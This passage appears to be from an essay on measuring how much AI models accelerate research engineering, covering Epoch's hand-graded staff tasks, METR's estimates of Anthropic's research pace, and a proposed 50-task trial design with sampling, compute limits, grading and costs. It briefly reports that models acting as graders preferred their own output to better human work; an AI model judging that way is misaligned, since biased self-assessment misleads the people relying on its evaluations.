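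Epoch AI came closer to ordinary work by testing models on tasks from its own staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Epoch graded the work by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

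The 17 points can't be converted into hours, because an employee can fix a badly labeled chart in minutes but may have to start again if the method is wrong. Hong found the more time-consuming kind of fault in research tasks, where models reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Epoch's work is mostly research about AI and involves less model training than a job at an AI company, so the gap may be larger or smaller in research engineering.

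### The pace of progress at Anthropic

In October 2026, METR assessed how much faster Anthropic's research as a whole was moving. A year's progress would take about eleven months at the low end of the range Lorica reported (1.1x) and about four months at the high end (2.9x).

This is a different quantity from the 1.8 in the fixed-task pilot, though the numbers are similar. A company's models can improve faster because it has bought more chips or hired more people, and researchers who work faster may still have to wait for the same cluster. Kwa's estimate from merged code is a third quantity, because it concerns individual researchers. Others at METR dispute that estimate.

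Much of the assessment's evidence also came from well-defined tasks, the kind on which models have improved most. If progress has been slower on choosing research directions, an average over all the abilities that matter would have risen by less than the benchmarks did. The internal evidence that Anthropic redacted to avoid helping other AI developers might not settle this either. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

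A trial with a good sample of tasks would measure how much time AI saves on the parts of research that benchmarks don't cover. That figure is now a guess, and it is one of the weakest inputs to estimates of the pace of progress, which the trial would not measure directly.

### Fifty tasks, repeated with each new model

One way to repair the main weakness of METR's method is to run it on a library of about 50 research tasks and repeat the trial whenever a much better model appears. With a between-task standard deviation of 0.4, drawing 50 tasks at random would leave the average speedup uncertain by a factor of 1.12, compared with 2.2 for one task. Four people per task, two with each model, would make 200 attempts. Including differences between people, under the same assumptions as in the earlier examples, raises the factor to about 1.22. A measured speedup of 1.8 would then imply an average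 between roughly 1.5 and 2.2.

Such a library could become outdated quickly. InnovationEval lost its central feature within months, when new models arrived that had apparently learned the paper. Sherburn has kept the *TasteVal* problems private for this reason. A library's organizers could do the same and replace perhaps ten tasks at a time, using the old and new tasks together in one round to check that the difficulty hasn't shifted.

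### Specifying a representative sample

Suppose an AI company and an outside evaluator want to know how much a new model speeds up the company's research engineering compared with the previous one. They could define the target work as all the hours the company's technical staff spent building, training and testing models over the past six months.

Next they need a list of tasks to sample from. METR's *Notes* include a study by Amy Deng that used 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with the coding agent Claude Code. Such transcripts record real requests in great detail but omit work done without the agent. The company could combine them with its records of code changes and training runs, and run a two-week diary study to find work that all three sources miss.

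The diary would also supply the weights, since good figures on how AI researchers divide their time don't exist. The numbers in this allocation are invented and only show the form it could take:

| Activity | Under 2 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 1 to 5 days | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing training and evaluation code | 4 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Debugging runs | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Optimizing speed | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
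| Choosing and designing experiments | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Analyzing results | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| All | 12 | 22 | 16 | 50 |

Within each cell, the organizers draw tasks at random, with probability proportional to each task's expected hours. METR's pilot would occupy one place in the third row.

Dividing the shortest tasks more finely by length would add little. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI models on 228 software tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Difficulty rises steadily with length above half an hour. These results are for AI working alone, but they suggest that the longer tasks will add more variety. The organizers also need several people to try each task beforehand, and should count those who give up. METR's estimates of how long a task AI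 can complete use the average time of successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raised those estimates by 28% to 47%, because the tasks were harder for people than the successful times implied.

The tasks should come from at least ten codebases, with no more than six from any one, so that a single well-organized project can't dominate the result. At least half should involve the large shared codebases the staff work in. For those tasks, the organizers should recruit people who know the code and randomly assign the model among them. Newcomers could do the remaining tasks. If 50 people each did four different tasks, two with each model, differences in skill would largely cancel out.

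Each task should come with the number of chips a researcher would normally have for it, and the limit must be the same for both models. About a third of the tasks might need no more than one chip, another third might need up to eight chips for a day, and the rest might go through the company's ordinary queue. The organizers should record active human hours, calendar time and chip-hours separately, because a model that saves ten hours of labor by running twice as many experiments might be useful to some teams but not to one that is waiting for chips.

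Two researchers who don't know which model a participant used should decide when the work is finished, using a standard that the task's original owner wrote before the trial. They should also grade some work finished before the trial, to measure how often they reject work the company accepted. For any claimed improvement in a model, the organizers should repeat the training from new random starting points, which would expose the kind of fishing for lucky results that Epoch found. AI graders could help with routine checks, but people should make the final decision because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

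The organizers could also have both models attempt all 50 tasks without a person. This would require only compute, and it would show whether AI saves people the most time on the tasks it does well alone. If the two sets of tasks match closely, autonomous tests could replace some later trials. If they don't, there is less reason to treat speedrun results as forecasts of faster research.

A comparison with no AI would be harder to arrange, but it might be possible for the 12 short tasks, since giving up AI for an hour or two is easier than giving it up for a week. It would give the whole series a no-AI baseline, though only for short tasks.

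Most of the cost comes from the long tasks. If the three lengths average one, five and 24 hours, one pass through the library takes 506 hours, and having four people do each task would take about 2,000 hours. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $300,000 before compute, or somewhat less if AI shortens the work. Leaving out the 16 longest tasks would save three quarters of that. But because the organizers drew tasks in proportion to hours, those 16 represent about a third of the company's research engineering, and they include half of the tasks on choosing experiments. The cheaper trial would provide no evidence about that work.
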